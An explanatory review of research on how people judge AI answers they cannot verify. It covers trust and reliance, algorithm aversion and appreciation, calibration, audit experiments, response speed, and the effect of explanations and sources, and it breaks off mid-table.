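# How people judge the quality of AI answers they cannot check, and what this means for grading and auditing

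## Trusting an answer that one cannot check

People who use AI assistants often have no practical way to check the answers, so they judge an answer by how much it explains, how it is worded, where it comes from and whether it fits what they already know. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied how good these judgements are, and some of their ideas come from earlier research on autopilots and factory controls.

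In an experiment reported in *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, 170 audit seniors, the staff who do much of the day-to-day work of an audit, reviewed a bank's allowance for loan losses, which is the sum it sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. The audit firm had evidence that management's figure was too low, which would mean that the bank was overstating its profit. Some of the auditors read that this evidence came from the firm's valuation specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system, with the same description of its accuracy. They then had to say how large a correction the bank should make. Auditors often lack the expertise to redo such a valuation, and nobody could have looked up the right figure, because an estimate of this kind has no objectively correct value.

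An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It composes an answer a word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation. Developers train the model further to give helpful and correct answers, and many assistants can search the web, but such a system still produces good wording much more easily than true content. A sentence with the wrong year in it reads just like one with the right year. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that wrong answers can sound fluent and convincing, and that people may act on them as if they were correct.

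For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) needed a right and a wrong answer to each of six factual questions, and they got both by sampling the same chatbot repeatedly. One question asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was the Champawat tigress. The wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito, which is a genus and not a single animal, but a hurried reader can easily miss that. The researchers had planned to take all their questions from a collection of questions that earlier models had answered wrongly, but newer models could answer most of them. So they wrote five of the six themselves, looking for points on which web sources conflict. The errors that better models still make may therefore be the ones that readers also find hard to spot, though six questions are weak evidence for that.

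### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that an answer, or its source, is reliable. Reliance is acting on the answer, whatever the person says about trusting it. A teacher trusts an AI's mark for an essay if she thinks it is probably right, and relies on it if she enters it in the gradebook. If she has to return ninety essays the next morning, she may well enter marks she doubts.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, describes a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and it grows out of a person's beliefs about a machine. Other factors can keep trust from leading to use. For example, an operator may trust a piece of automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth.

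Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Lee and See give examples of both that predate chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation. In the older literature, the terms for these are misuse and disuse. Both are behaviors. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as something people do, usually unintentionally, and distinguishes it from how they feel about the system.

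Under these definitions, overreliance can be reasonable. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a system that is right 99 times in 100 has overrelied on it in that case, but may still have made a sensible decision.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion, by contrast, are tendencies in the person. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a bookkeeper with a $4,200 invoice on the desk might record $2,400 because the software read it that way. Without the invoice, recording the wrong amount would still be overreliance, but the bookkeeper would not be ignoring contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, as when a homeowner rejects a program's valuation but would have accepted the same figure from a surveyor. It is one of several causes of underreliance.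 Another is people's belief that they can decide well enough alone, which Raees and Papangelis (2026) mention in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice.

The audit seniors showed algorithm aversion only when the bank's management had reached its figure by a well-defined, systematic procedure. In that case, the seniors proposed smaller corrections if the contrary evidence came from the AI system than if it came from human specialists. When management's procedure left more to judgement, the source of the evidence made no such difference.

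### Why an answer can be uncheckable

Readers often do not know enough to check an AI's answer. A patient who asks an AI to explain a scan would need a radiologist's training to tell whether the explanation is right, and with that training would have had less need to ask.

Other people could check an answer but do not have the time. Yazan and colleagues cite a count in which 88% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking, which is more than anyone can look up. Their own experiment made checking very easy. Each of the 199 participants answered six questions while viewing a chatbot's answer, which was wrong about half the time, with a web search button beneath it. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right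 made no detectable difference to who checked. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, so checking seems to have been largely a matter of habit.

Opening more ordinary websites did not predict a right answer either. But the researchers had picked questions on which search results mislead, so web search would probably do better on everyday questions.

Sometimes there is no agreed standard to check an answer against. Two experienced teachers can give the same essay different marks, and two valuers can put different figures on the same doubtful loan, without either having made a mistake. More time and knowledge would narrow the range of defensible answers but would not reduce it to one.

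Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after buying it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to search goods, such as a shirt, which a shopper can judge before paying, and experience goods, such as a restaurant meal, which a customer can judge after eating. Car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that the customer can see whether the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. *The Economics of Credence Goods* notes that buyers may also be unable to observe what they received, so the customer may not know which of the two repairs the mechanic carried out.

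The buyer's knowledge seems to matter. Dulleck and Kerschbamer report a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may also be healthier than other people, so unnecessary surgery may not explain the whole gap. Audits are also hard for buyers to judge. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, a study of the largest US audit firms, finds that clients pay more for a partner who specialises in their industry even when the audit is simple. However, specialisation is associated with fewer later corrections of the accounts only when the audit is difficult.

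Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, applies the idea to language models, because a person who uses one as a main source of expert knowledge cannot adequately evaluate its expertise. In Erlei's experimental markets, where advice sellers could profit by cheating, people were less willing to approach an AI expert than a human one unless a rule made the expert liable for solving the problem.

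The comparison with credence goods is imperfect. The mechanic in the economists' example knows what the car needs and may lie about it, so the remedies economists discuss, such as warranties or a look at the replaced part, change the mechanic's incentives or expose the lie. But an AI's answer can be wrong when nobody, including the AI's makers, knows better at the time. Some AI answers also aren't credence goods, because users can discover the faults themselves, for example when they run computer code and it crashes.

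### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 are right. A reader who cannot check them can still judge them well or badly in two separate ways.

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is in a set of answers and how many of them are right. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a reader who is 80% confident in each is perfectly calibrated, and one who is 95% confident in each is overconfident. Experiments with language models have measured this gap. But even the calibrated reader doesn't know which 20 answers are wrong. If she has time to check 20 and picks them at random, she can expect to find four of the errors and miss the other 16.

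She lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Lee and See describe a related concept called resolution, which is how finely a person's trust varies with what the machine can do. A person can also have discrimination without calibration. Suppose 80% of an assistant's answers are right, and a reader is 60% confident in each right answer and 10% confident in each wrong one. His average confidence is 50%, so he greatly underestimates the assistant, but he could still sort the right answers from the wrong ones without a mistake.

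Suppose two readers, Anna and Ben, accept or reject each answer. Anna accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Ben accepts the same 72 right answers but only 4 of the wrong ones.

| Reader | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Ben | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |
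| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Anna accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. She rejects ten answers, but she picks them no better than chance, so 80% of the 90 she accepts are right, the same share as before she rejected any. She would have done better to accept everything. Ben accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so about 95% of the answers he accepts are right. They underrely equally, each rejecting eight right answers, and differ only in overreliance, with Anna accepting 18 wrong answers and Ben 4.

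The last row shows how easy it is to do well on one count alone. Someone who rejects every answer catches all 20 errors but also rejects the 80 correct ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, therefore requires any test of catching the AI's errors to also measure whether people leave its correct output alone.

### What the usual measures catch and miss

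The simplest way to study trust is to ask people about it. Questionnaires typically have people rate statements about a system on a scale from one to seven. This measures what they believe about the system, but not how they act on that belief or whether acting that way is wise. Yazan and colleagues gave participants a four-item trust questionnaire. Participants with higher trust scores were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out across all the questions, so trust scores did not predict overall accuracy.

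Acceptance rates, the share of answers that people go along with, do measure behaviour, but they don't separate accepting right answers from accepting wrong ones. Ben's rate in the example is 76%, but a reader who accepted 76 answers at random would have the same rate, with about 61 of them right and 15 wrong. People can also agree with an answer without relying on it, when they would have given the same answer unaided. Many experimenters therefore ask for a first answer before they show the advice. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results for experiments that measured overreliance and underreliance through behaviour, and kept 22, of which 20 used this two-step design. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so the experiments provide little evidence about experts.

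For answers that are numbers, the two-step design yields a finer measure, the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 60, sees advice of 80 and settles on 75 has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.75. The weight runs from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it fully. In earlier research with human advisers, people moved only 30 to 35% of the way on average, although averaging their own estimate with that of a randomly chosen adviser would usually have made them more accurate.

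The measure does not depend on the correct answer. If the correct number was 62, moving from 60 to 75 increased the error from 2 to 13, but the weight is still 0.75. The measure is also undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and it requires a first guess, which people seldom write down before asking a chatbot.

### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to disagree about whether people hold it against advice that it comes from a machine.

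Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of their five experiments, 361 people played a university admissions officer and forecast how real business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Participants first saw how well the model did over 15 students, how well they did themselves, both, or neither. Each then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

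The model forecast better than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's for the students, and nearly twice as large in a second task about airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model forecast and seen its errors were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing their own larger errors did not put people off their own forecasts as much.

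Expectations may partly explain this. In one of the airline experiments, participants with no experience of the model thought it would place 30 of the 50 US states at exactly the right rank, but it placed only six correctly. People's choices were also only loosely related to their stated confidence, since most of those who said they were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

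*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the reverse. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, were advised that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. The advice was the average of many earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as either other participants' average or the output of an algorithm. People moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. The true weight was 164 pounds, so the greater reliance on the advice was justified. The pattern held for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction, although researchers whom the team asked to predict the result expected aversion to the algorithm.

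Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team asked. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people a machine's mistakes and then had them choose between the machine and a person, usually themselves. Logg and colleagues showed no mistakes and compared machine advice with human advice. The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Logg and colleagues also complain that other researchers cite the 2015 Dietvorst paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. The complaint is fair, because people in that paper's control groups, who had not seen the model err, chose it more often than the human.

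The conditions of the 2019 experiments seem closer to those of people who cannot check an answer. A reader who cannot recognise a mistake does not see the machine make one, and Dietvorst and colleagues themselves expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. However, both teams worked with bare numbers, while an AI assistant surrounds its answer with prose, which gives the reader much more information to judge by but can also mislead them.

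## How people judge an answer that explains little

An AI assistant asked for a figure may give only the figure, or add a sentence that merely restates it. Perceived non-elaboration is a reader's impression that an answer leaves out the reasons, method or detail behind it. Two readers can form different impressions of the same answer. If an answer says to take a pill with food, a pharmacist may feel that nothing is missing because she already knows the reason, while the patient wonders why food matters.

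An answer can be short and still complete, though short answers often seem to explain little. If someone asks whether 91 is prime, "No, 91 is 7 times 13" is complete and includes the proof. A 300-word answer about refinancing a mortgage can list general considerations without explaining why the borrower asking should wait.

The same text can leave a different impression depending on how it appears on the screen. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put one prompt to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. When a chatbot had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly either generated a fresh answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or replayed the stored one, which appeared in a fraction of a second. Across 265 texts that visitors saw in both forms, the same text won 57% of its votes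 when it appeared gradually and 29% when it was replayed, excluding ties. Voters also called the text less complete and more often superficial when it was replayed.

A one-line answer may follow a minute of reasoning that the reader never sees, because some models work through a problem at length before they reply. An assistant can also write a plausible explanation for an answer it reached in some other way.

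Psychologists also use "elaboration" to mean careful processing, a reader's effortful weighing of what an answer says. Here the word refers to explanation in the answer itself, which a reader may find missing. The two are easy to confuse, but they are separate, since a person can think hard about a one-line answer or skim a long one.

### From missing reasons to a worse answer

A reader who marks an answer down for being bare seems to reason roughly like this:

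1. The answer gives no reasons.
2. So whatever produced it had no good reasons.
3. So the answer is probably worse than one that comes with reasons.

An answer can be correct and come from a reliable method even if it shows no working. Given 17 × 24, a pocket calculator shows only 408, which is right. People accept this without seeing the working because they already know how well calculators perform. They usually know much less about how a chatbot arrived at a number, so they have more reason to want the working.

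Suppose a nurse asks an assistant for a dose of paracetamol for a child who weighs 40 pounds, or about 18 kilograms. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, a common dose, the answer is about 270 milligrams. A program that took the 40 to mean kilograms would answer 600. If the assistant gives only the dose, the nurse cannot tell which weight it used, but a single line of working would show her. The dose may well be correct, and the assistant may have had grounds for it, but the nurse should not act on it because she cannot check it without the working.

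The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a harder case. This long-standing conjecture in algebra concerned maps built from polynomials, which might take in three numbers and return three others. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample, found with the AI model Fable, showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

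A reader can verify such a formula by computing one determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which cannot happen if the map can be undone. The formula does not show how anyone found it. Tao's remark about brute force suggests that finding it took a good deal of work, but that does not affect whether it is correct. The inference therefore fails completely for a mathematician. A reader who cannot do the algebra is in the same position as the nurse, except that asking for the working would not help much.

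Bare answers are less likely to be right than explained ones only if an assistant leaves out its reasons more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right. If it gives no reasons for 24 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, 24 of its 36 bare answers (67%) are right, and a reader should be warier of them. If it gives no reasons for 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones, 80% of its bare answers are right, the same as for its answers overall, so the lack of reasons doesn't help a reader judge whether an answer is right.

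Distrusting answers that give no reasons can also be a mistake, because most of them may be right. Chen and colleagues note that difficult questions draw long answers, so the bare answers may be mostly answers to easy questions. If the assistant omits reasons from 40 right answers and only 4 wrong ones, 91% of the bare answers are right.

Unexplained answers from human advisers are plausibly worse than explained ones, because someone who has no reasons will often struggle to make up good ones on the spot. But a language model can give reasons for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, so the habit of trusting unexplained answers less may serve people badly with models, though it serves them fairly well with each other.

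### Why brevity can suggest ignorance or confidence

The philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, from *Logic and Conversation* (1975), is that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are trying to follow this maxim, so they look for an explanation when someone says too little.

In one of Grice's examples, a person planning a trip asks where a friend lives, and someone answers "Somewhere in the South of France". This is less than the traveller needs, most likely because the speaker doesn't know the town and won't guess. The traveller concludes as much, although the speaker didn't say so.

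Saying too much can also raise doubts. Grice imagined someone who is asked whether something is true and replies that it is, that it is certain, and that there is specific evidence for it. The listener may wonder whether the speaker is really that sure. By the same logic, a plain "yes" can sound confident, since people don't usually argue for what they think is obvious.

How a listener interprets a short answer depends on how much they expected to hear. "Canberra" fully answers a question about the capital of Australia, but a client who asks about a pension fund and is told only "Sell" will think the adviser either careless or extremely sure.

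These inferences make sense when a speaker knows what the listener needs and chooses how much to say. But the length of a chatbot's answer depends largely on its training, any instructions a company has added, and whether the user asked it to be brief. A short answer that a reader takes as a sign of ignorance may instead be the result of that training or those instructions.

### The elaboration likelihood model

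In the 1980s, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model, a more general theory of when people weigh a message and when they rely on simpler cues. They developed it mainly to explain persuasion. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, applied it to auditors who receive advice from an AI system.

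According to the model, how hard a person thinks about a message depends on motivation and capacity. Motivation is the willingness to make the effort, and this willingness tends to be greater when the outcome matters to the person. Capacity covers ability, such as relevant knowledge, and opportunity, such as having time and something to think about.

In the elaboration likelihood model, a person with plenty of motivation and ability to think about a message takes the central route. She examines the arguments, compares them with what she already knows and works them into an overall view. If she lacks either motivation or ability, she takes the peripheral route and relies on a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right. Patients do this when they accept a doctor's advice with little explanation. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and most judgements fall between them.

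An answer that explains little gives the reader less opportunity to think it through. A bank's risk officer may be highly motivated and know a lot about property, but she cannot weigh the assumptions behind a valuation if the report doesn't state them. She still has to decide, so she is left with surface cues, such as who produced the figure and how professional the report looks. The model therefore predicts that the source of an answer will matter more when the answer explains less.

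The lack of explanation can itself be one of these cues, if the reader follows a rule such as "thorough work comes with a long report". But a risk officer who marks the valuation down because it omits the expected rent has taken the central route and found a real gap. Careless and careful readers can therefore give a bare answer the same low rating, and an experimenter who sees only the rating cannot tell which kind of reader gave it.

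### An experiment with audit managers

Commerford and Holman tested the prediction on 98 audit managers with an average of seven years in public accounting. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, funded the work and helped recruit the managers. They reviewed the accounts of a fictional insurance company that had set aside $560 million to pay claims. The audit firm's own specialist estimated that the company needed $588 million, which implied a shortfall of $28 million, enough to matter in the audit.

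The two sides disagreed about how much people would travel after the pandemic, which mattered because more driving brings more accidents and claims. The company's management expected travel to stay 16% below historical levels, and the specialist expected it to stay 10% below. Each manager then proposed a correction to the accounts. Proposing no correction would have meant siding with management, and proposing $28 million would have meant accepting the specialist's figure in full.

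The experiment randomly assigned managers to one of four groups in a 2 × 2 design. The specialist was either the firm's internal valuation group or its AI system, and the descriptions gave both the same standing. The specialist's memo was either a brief one that named the estimation technique and stated the 10% assumption, or a detailed one that had the same text plus five reasons to expect travel to recover. One reason was that people were still using public transport 35% less than normal and so were driving more.

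The managers noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the specificity of the specialist's reasons at 3.54 on average for the brief memo and 5.02 for the detailed one, which is close to a direct measure of perceived non-elaboration. The corrections that they proposed were as follows:

| Source of the evidence | Brief memo (mean, $ million) | Detailed memo (mean, $ million) |
|---|---|---|
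| Human specialists | 19.20 | 15.74 |
| AI system | 12.76 | 16.66 |

With the brief memo, managers moved 69% of the way to the specialist's figure if the memo came from people and 46% if it came from the AI system, a gap of $6.44 million. With the detailed memo, the gap was only $0.92 million, and managers moved further when the memo came from the AI system.

Only the gap with the brief memo is statistically significant. If the source made no difference, the probability of a gap at least that large in the predicted direction would be 0.02 (the one-tailed p-value). The more usual two-tailed test, which counts gaps in either direction, gives about 0.04. The small gap with the detailed memo has a p-value of 0.76. Corrections based on the AI system's evidence were $3.90 million higher with the detailed memo than with the brief one (p = 0.10, one-tailed), and those based on the human specialists'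 evidence were $3.46 million lower (p = 0.13, one-tailed), but with groups of 23 to 28 people, chance could easily have produced either difference.

The evidence for the most interesting claim, that detail weakens the effect of the source, is weaker than the table suggests. A direct test of whether the gap differed between the memos gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.05, or about 0.09 two-tailed. Commerford and Holman's main test has a p-value of 0.04, but it gives weight only to the two groups with the brief memo, so it largely repeats the comparison between them.

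The study also looked for signs that the detailed memo made managers think harder. Those who read it spent longer on the case, said they understood the specialist's process better, and used more words such as "how" and "what" when they justified their corrections. None of these differences is significant at the 5% level, even on a one-tailed test, and a longer memo takes longer to read anyway. Counting such words is also an odd way to measure thinking. The paper's example of a justification with many of them argues for the full correction because the valuation group specialises in these estimates and knows what to expect. That argument relies on the source's expertise, as people do under the model when they are not weighing the evidence.

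The detailed memo also contained better evidence. A manager who moved towards the AI system's figure after reading five reasons for it may have found them convincing. In the AI groups, managers who read the detailed memo agreed more with the system's assumptions, and those who agreed more proposed larger corrections. Detail did not increase agreement among managers who dealt with human specialists. The insurer was fictional, so nobody knows the correct reserve, and the results cannot show which managers judged best. Those who had a brief memo from human specialists may have trusted it too much.

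The paper dates from April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and only 18 of the 98 managers had ever used an AI system. Auditors who now use one every week might react differently. *Tell Me More?*, an October 2022 conference abstract with nearly the same wording, reports the same pattern of results but gives no figures.

### Effort and delay

People also judge quality by how much effort they think something took, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Chen and colleagues describe experiments from 2004 in which people rated a poem or painting more highly when told it had taken longer to make. In later experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, users valued the service more when they watched a display of the search in progress than when they got identical results at once. The number of sites the service actually searched did not affect how much they valued it.

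A bare answer shows little sign of effort, and an instant one shows even less. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of speed in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They gave 240 people writing or advice tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving an email to a friend, with help from the language model GPT-4o. They made the first word of each reply appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest followed at a fixed pace.

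People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many participants took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though some who waited a long time grew frustrated or began to doubt its reliability. The model wrote its answers live, so the groups did not read identical texts, but the delay did not influence what it wrote. The delay also did not change how people worked with the assistant, such as how often they sent it new requests, and there is no sign that it affected how much they relied on the answers.

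*Faster Isn't Better*, NYU's own report on the study, identifies 9 seconds as the delay with the highest usefulness ratings. This is weak evidence that 9 seconds is ideal because, as Chen and colleagues point out, ratings after 9 and 20 seconds did not differ.

Other evidence favours speed. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with virtual agents that replied at three different speeds. An agent with the shortest delay, 1.5 seconds, was the favourite of 31 people, compared with the 18 expected by chance. An agent with the longest delay, 6.5 seconds, was the least favourite of 33. However, people were choosing an agent they liked talking to, not judging how much thought went into an answer. Chen and colleagues also cite research in which people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate.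 Prediction seems easy for a machine, so people gave the algorithms no credit for the extra effort.

The largest test, by Chen and colleagues, used 324,029 conversations on the French website, where some answers arrived late because the companies running the models were overloaded. Doubling the wait did not detectably make an answer more likely to win the vote, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points. It did make visitors slightly less likely to ask a second question. So although people in the laboratory gave answers credit for a slow start, they may not do so in ordinary use, at least when they can see the answer being written.

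The penalty for text that appeared all at once was far larger than any effect of waiting. Voters may have thought that less work went into it, or they may have skimmed it because it was harder to read than text that appeared at a comfortable pace. Chen and colleagues' data cannot separate these explanations, and only the first involves the effort heuristic.

### Fluent errors and curt correct answers

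Good wording can make up for mistakes when people judge an answer. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

Users may have rated the systems equally because they noticed some of the eloquent system's errors and marked it down for them, but marked it up by as much for its style. Or they may have missed the errors and cared little about style. In either case, their ratings would not have helped them decide which system to believe. The result also concerns curtness, which is broader than a lack of explanation. A curt reply can also lack warmth and polish, and people may dislike it for any of these reasons.

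Research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar suggests that a conversational manner itself makes people trust a chatbot more. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), written for Penn State University, where Sundar works, reports that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation weakens people's usual belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch. If so, a chatty answer gains trust without giving any more reasons than a curt one, and people may trust terse answers less partly because they sound like a machine.

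### The preference for short answers

Some research finds that people prefer short answers. *AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex* (Esposito, 2025) compared five AI search systems and reports that 47% of participants preferred the one with the most concise answers, while 4% preferred ChatGPT, the wordiest. The paper analyses only one question in detail, which asked what a well-known repository of research papers is. The most popular system answered it in 113 words and ChatGPT in 466.

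Esposito founded the company that makes the winning system, and the paper gives the number of participants only as an estimate of 10,000. Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show that length decided the result. The runner-up, with 21%, used 237 words and cited no sources. It beat a system that used 195 words, and another that used 243 words and cited ten sources. Participants also judged which answer they would read to the end, share or return to, and people can prefer to read a short answer without thinking it more likely to be true.

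*Shorter and Simpler* (2025), from Penn State, tested the effect of letting people change the length of AI answers, so it is not the further support its title suggests. It had 194 people ask Google's Gemini about four health topics, some of whom could, or had to, make the answers shorter or longer. Changing the answers gave people a greater sense of control, and those who felt more in control were more satisfied, found the source more credible and were more inclined to check the facts. The benefit came from having a choice of length, which included the option to ask for more explanation.

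People can prefer concise answers and still dislike unexplained ones. Esposito's winning answer was short, but it cited four sources, so readers who wanted grounds for its claims could find them. An experiment would have to vary length and reasons separately to show which of them readers respond to. *Believing the Machine* (Shipton, Hartley and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of experiments on ChatGPT-style answers. One would vary how much the answers elaborate, while sensors record people's physical reactions and questionnaires measure their trust.

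## What explanations, sources and contradictions do to trust

If readers mark an answer down for giving no reasons, adding reasons should raise their opinion of it. This makes them better judges only if it raises their opinion of right answers more than of wrong ones. If both rise equally, readers trust the assistant more but are no better at telling which of its answers to accept.

### What a model knows and what readers think it knows

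When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can read these probabilities, but users rarely see them. A model that gives option B a probability of 70% is, in this sense, 70% confident in B. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared this internal confidence with the confidence of people who read the model's answers.

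According to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers's university, the team gave 301 people sets of 40 questions from a test bank that ranges from high-school to professional level. In the first experiment, participants saw a model's answer and default explanation for each question, then judged how likely the answer was to be correct.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain how researchers score such judgements. To measure calibration, researchers group the answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% confident in another 50, of which 30 are right. She is off by 20 percentage points in the first group and 0 in the second, which averages to an expected calibration error of 10 points.

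A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and sorting the answers perfectly gives 1.

Researchers can measure calibration and discrimination in both the readers and the model. Steyvers's team called the mismatch between what the model knows and what people think it knows the calibration gap. Their discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model separate right answers from wrong ones. Participants consistently overestimated how often the model was right, and its default explanations did not let them tell which answers were likely to be correct.

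GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had confidence levels that could have helped people judge its answers. Steyvers and Peters report an AUC of 0.778 for the model on multiple-choice questions, meaning that its confidence would be higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time. The model was also overconfident, though larger models tend to be less so and to separate right answers from wrong ones better.

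Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

In a further experiment, the team began each answer with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, depending on its internal confidence. Readers' confidence rose and fell with this wording, and they became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In effect, they were relying on the model's ability to tell the two apart. A reader who knows nothing about the subject cannot expect to sort answers better than the model's confidence does. Given pairs of one right and one wrong answer from GPT-3.5, she would still rank the wrong one as more likely to be correct more than a fifth of the time.

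Ordinary assistants may not offer this help. Steyvers and Peters note that models seem to avoid expressing uncertainty, and a model's stated confidence tends to be less informative than its internal probabilities.

Readers also respond to expressions of confidence that are unrelated to accuracy. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a drug. The researchers added signs of high or low confidence to many of the answers, regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the signs of confidence affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were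 small.

People may also interpret a confidence label differently. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues heard a percentage described as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to.

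Other displays of confidence can lower trust. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a study of 4,927 people, found that colouring parts of an answer by the model's confidence made people trust it less, even when some of the text was green for high confidence. Trust that matches a model's average accuracy also does not guarantee good decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions, because they could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones with similar scores.

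### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they ended up agreeing with it in 9. Several participants said that a fuller explanation made them more willing to rely on an answer.

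The participants then tried the same questions again, using follow-up prompts such as a request to explain step by step. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19.

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked each of 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers. Each question came with a response from a fictional assistant called Theta. The response included an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Each participant saw each of these four combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

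| Theta's response contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
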